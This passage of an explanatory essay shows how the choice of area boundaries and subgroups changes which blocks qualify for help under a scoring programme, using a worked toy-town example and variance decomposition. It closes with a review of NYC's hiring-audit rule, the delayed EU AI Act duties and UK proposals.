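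| Map | District scores | Blocks that qualify | People in need reached | Flip rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official quarters | 50, 20, 30, 20 | A1, B1, A2, B2 | 200 | – | 0 |
| Rows | 26, 44, 28, 22 | A2, B2, C2, D2 | 140 | 25% | +33 |
| Columns | 30, 50, 30, 10 | B1, B2, B3, B4 | 220 | 25% | −22 |
| Shifted squares | 36, 47, 10, 24, 33, 10 | B1, C1, B2, C2 | 170 | 25% | +8 |
| Irregular 1 | 36, 17, 43, 24 | B2, A3, B3, A4 | 160 | 37.5% | −6 |
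| Irregular 2 | 30, 38, 24, 28 | None | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Single blocks | 6 to 74 | B1, A2, B2, C2, B3 | 250 | 18.75% | −14 |

The average flip rate is 26%, but on average 58% of the people who currently get help would lose it on another map. The 11 blocks that qualify on some maps and not others have 1,100 residents. The remaining 500 residents never qualify, and nobody qualifies on every map.

The evaluator should report ranks as well as designations. Block B2, for example, is in the highest-scoring district on all seven maps, but it loses its help on the second irregular map because that district scores only 38. Block A1's rank is less stable. On the official map, no residents live in districts that score higher than A1's, but 50% do when the districts are rows.

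A stable designation can still be wrong. Block C3 never qualifies because relatively few of its residents are behind on their bills, even though 40% need help. This error can be found by comparing the scores with the survey, but not by changing the boundaries.

Retraining changes which blocks qualify on only one map, the rows. When the program is trained on rows, the best line is score = (percentage behind on bills) + 10, and the rows score 28, 37, 29 and 26. Row 2 no longer qualifies, so 400 more people go without help. The flip rate for rows stays at 25%, because it compares each map only with the official one. On the other maps, the slope of the line varies from 1.6 to 2.3 (with districts weighted by population), but the same blocks qualify.

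For the re-audit, the evaluator keeps the official list of recipients. The programme misses 58% of Asian residents in need and 58% of White residents in need, so an audit using these broad groups finds no gap. But the programme misses 15 of the 60 Korean residents in need (25%) and 55 of the 60 Indian residents in need (92%). If those 60 Indian residents are a random sample of those the programme will deal with in later years, the 95% interval for the miss rate is 82% to 96%. Grouping residents by area instead shows a gap of 77 percentage points between north and south, and 62.5 between west and east.

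### Dividing the variation among choices

Besides boundaries, the designers of a score choose thresholds, indicators and ways of combining them. In 2005, Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola described how to test composite indicators, or indexes built from several measures, by varying many such choices together. They used a method from the mathematician Ilya Sobol that divides the variance of the results among the choices.

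For each option of one choice, the evaluator averages the result over all the other choices. The variance of those averages, divided by the total variance, is that choice's share:

S = Var(average result for each option) ÷ Var(all results)

The town can serve as an example of the test, which compares how many people in need get help under two maps and two thresholds.

| | Threshold 40 | Threshold 30 | Average |
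|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters | 200 | 320 | 260 |
| Rows | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Average | 170 | 230 | 200 |

The four results differ from their mean of 200 by 0, 120, −60 and −60, so their variance is 5,400. The averages for the two maps are each 60 from the mean, which gives a variance of 3,600, or two-thirds of the total. The averages for the two thresholds are each 30 from the mean, which gives 900, or one-sixth. The remaining sixth is an interaction between map and threshold, because lowering the threshold adds the south-western quarter on one map but changes nothing on the map that uses rows.

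Changing one choice at a time from the official design would not fully separate these effects. The official design uses quarters and a threshold of 40. Changing only the threshold adds 120 people, while changing only the map removes 60. The threshold therefore looks twice as important, but the map has the larger variance share.

The share of the variation attributed to each choice also depends on the options tested. With thresholds of 40 and 42, for example, the same districts qualify, so the map accounts for all the variation. An evaluator should therefore choose the options in advance, as with the maps, and publish them beside the shares. When there are many choices, a computer can estimate the shares from a few thousand random combinations of options.

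### Objections to the test

An evaluator can estimate how often a block qualifies by sampling the possible maps, which are often too many to check one by one. Sixteen blocks can form four connected districts of four blocks in 117 ways, but a 9 × 9 grid can form nine equal districts in more than 700 trillion. With 1,000 independent random maps, the margin of error is about three percentage points. A sample is less suited to finding extremes, since the widest gap tends to grow as the evaluator draws more maps. The range that contains the middle 90% of results is more stable.

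Block B2 qualifies on six of the seven maps. This 86% share is exact, but it measures only how often the block qualifies across the listed maps, not how likely the block is to deserve help.

Fine-grained data may also be private or noisy. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) warns that AI can identify people in data without names from rare combinations of details, and that the risk depends on which models and other data are available. An agency can reduce this risk by running the evaluator's code itself and releasing only totals, with small groups left out. An agency with no data below the tract level can still test different ways of merging tracts, but it can't test smaller units.

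To measure noise, the evaluator can keep the official map and repeat the calculation on many simulated samples. If new samples alone change 10% of designations, and new samples and new boundaries together change 12%, better data would probably help more than better boundaries.

A more serious objection is that an auditor can pick the result by picking the map. In the town, one auditor could use rows and report that the programme misses Asian residents more often, while another could use columns and report the opposite. Fixing the list of maps in advance stops auditors from choosing one after seeing the results, but an auditor who knows the town can still fill the list with maps likely to give the result they want. The agency, its critics and the residents should therefore all be able to propose maps, and the audit should report the result for every map. Anyone can add a map later if the report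 labels it as a late addition.

Testing a score with different units also takes time and skill. Cai and Hao list seven reasons why analysts ignore the modifiable areal unit problem in *Guiding Geospatial Analysis Processes in Dealing with Modifiable Areal Unit Problems*, including tight deadlines, the convenience of default boundaries and a belief that the effect is too small to matter. They propose software that detects data grouped by area and repeats the analysis with other units.

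In Cai and Hao's hypothetical example, a police analyst in Baltimore plans patrols from a map of crime hotspots by neighbourhood. Their prototype software redraws the map by census tract, and the hotspots change markedly. It then offers a smooth map of crime density, which needs no district boundaries. The analyst still plans by neighbourhood, because that is how the police divide their work, but uses the density map to check which hotspots to trust. Cai and Hao had not yet tested whether the prototype helps real analysts.

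### What to do about unstable designations

If many designations depend on the map, the agency could give each resident a share of the full grant equal to the share of maps on which their block qualifies. In the town, residents of B2 would get six-sevenths of a grant and residents of A1 one-seventh. The total cost would fall from 400 full grants to 357. Proportional grants would depend less on where the boundaries happen to fall, but here the share of the money reaching people in need would drop from 50% to 46%.

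They can also make a programme harder to understand. Saxena and colleagues object to fuzzy boundaries for school districts because a poor family may make sacrifices to move into a better district, and can plan the move only if it knows where the boundary is. A published table of tiers would reduce this uncertainty, as long as the tiers did not change every time someone drew new random maps.

Individual review does much better in this example. If the council interviewed all 1,100 residents of the 11 unstable blocks and judged every case correctly, it would find 370 people in need and could help them all with fewer than 400 grants. It would still miss the 110 people in need in the five blocks that never qualify, 40 of them in C3. Leaving people to apply for a review would be cheaper than interviewing everyone, but Saxena and colleagues cite research in which complicated applications and not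 knowing the rules kept poor families from benefits they were entitled to.

Finer data on areas would help only a little. If the council scored single blocks, 250 of 500 grants, or 50%, would go to people in need, the same share as now. Even if it knew every block's true rate and gave 400 grants to the four neediest blocks, only 230 (57.5%) would go to people in need, because every block contains both people who need help and people who don't.

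### What current rules require

New York City requires audits of hiring software, and its rule specifies the social units. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), issued by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the auditor must compare sexes, racial and ethnic categories, and combinations of the two. The measure is the impact ratio:

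impact ratio = selection rate of a category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category

For tools that score applicants, the rate is the share of a category that scores above the median. DCWP's example with 168 applicants can serve as a small re-audit. The lowest ratio is 0.82 when applicants are grouped by sex, 0.58 by race, and 0.33 by both, although no applicant's score changes. The 0.33 is for the 12 Asian women in the example.

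The auditor may leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the people in the data. In the rule's other example, only one combined category, Native American and Alaska Native women, has a ratio below 0.80, the level that US federal guidelines generally treat as evidence of adverse impact. Their ratio is 0.789, but they make up only 17 of 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could omit it. If one more of these women had been selected, the ratio would have been 0.90, which supports the case for caution with a group this small. The auditor must still justify the omission and publish the group's number of applicants and selection rate, from which a reader can work out the ratio.

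The required categories are the broad federal ones, so an audit can report on Asian women without separating Korean from Indian applicants. The rule also lets an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool. If the tool favours men at one firm and women at another, the combined figures could show no gap.

The rule has been in effect since July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists planned changes to the city's consumer protection rules but no amendment to this one. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that state auditors found little proactive enforcement and inadequate reviews of the bias audits.

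The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses of AI, including credit scoring that can deny someone a loan and software that sorts job applications. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and to take account of the geographical setting where the system will operate, but it doesn't specify which areas or social groups to compare.

Those duties are not yet in force because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Technical standards could eventually specify how to test for bias, but by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes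 that the amendment also extends the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias. This may make it easier to audit narrowly defined groups.

Britain has no equivalent law and relies on existing regulators to apply broad principles. In March, the Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) asked those regulators to adopt a common framework that would require measures of uncertainty, analysis of subgroups and tests of robustness. The society's July paper, which comes closer to the problem of units, discusses a new kind of financial guidance in which firms make recommendations to groups of similar customers instead of individuals. The society found that firms using such systems typically don't disclose how they form the groups or how sensitive the advice is to differences within them, and it wants the financial regulator's guidance to stress that firms should be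 open about both. It also wants regulators to have the power to make firms produce new evidence about high-risk systems, which could include the results of rescoring people under other groupings.
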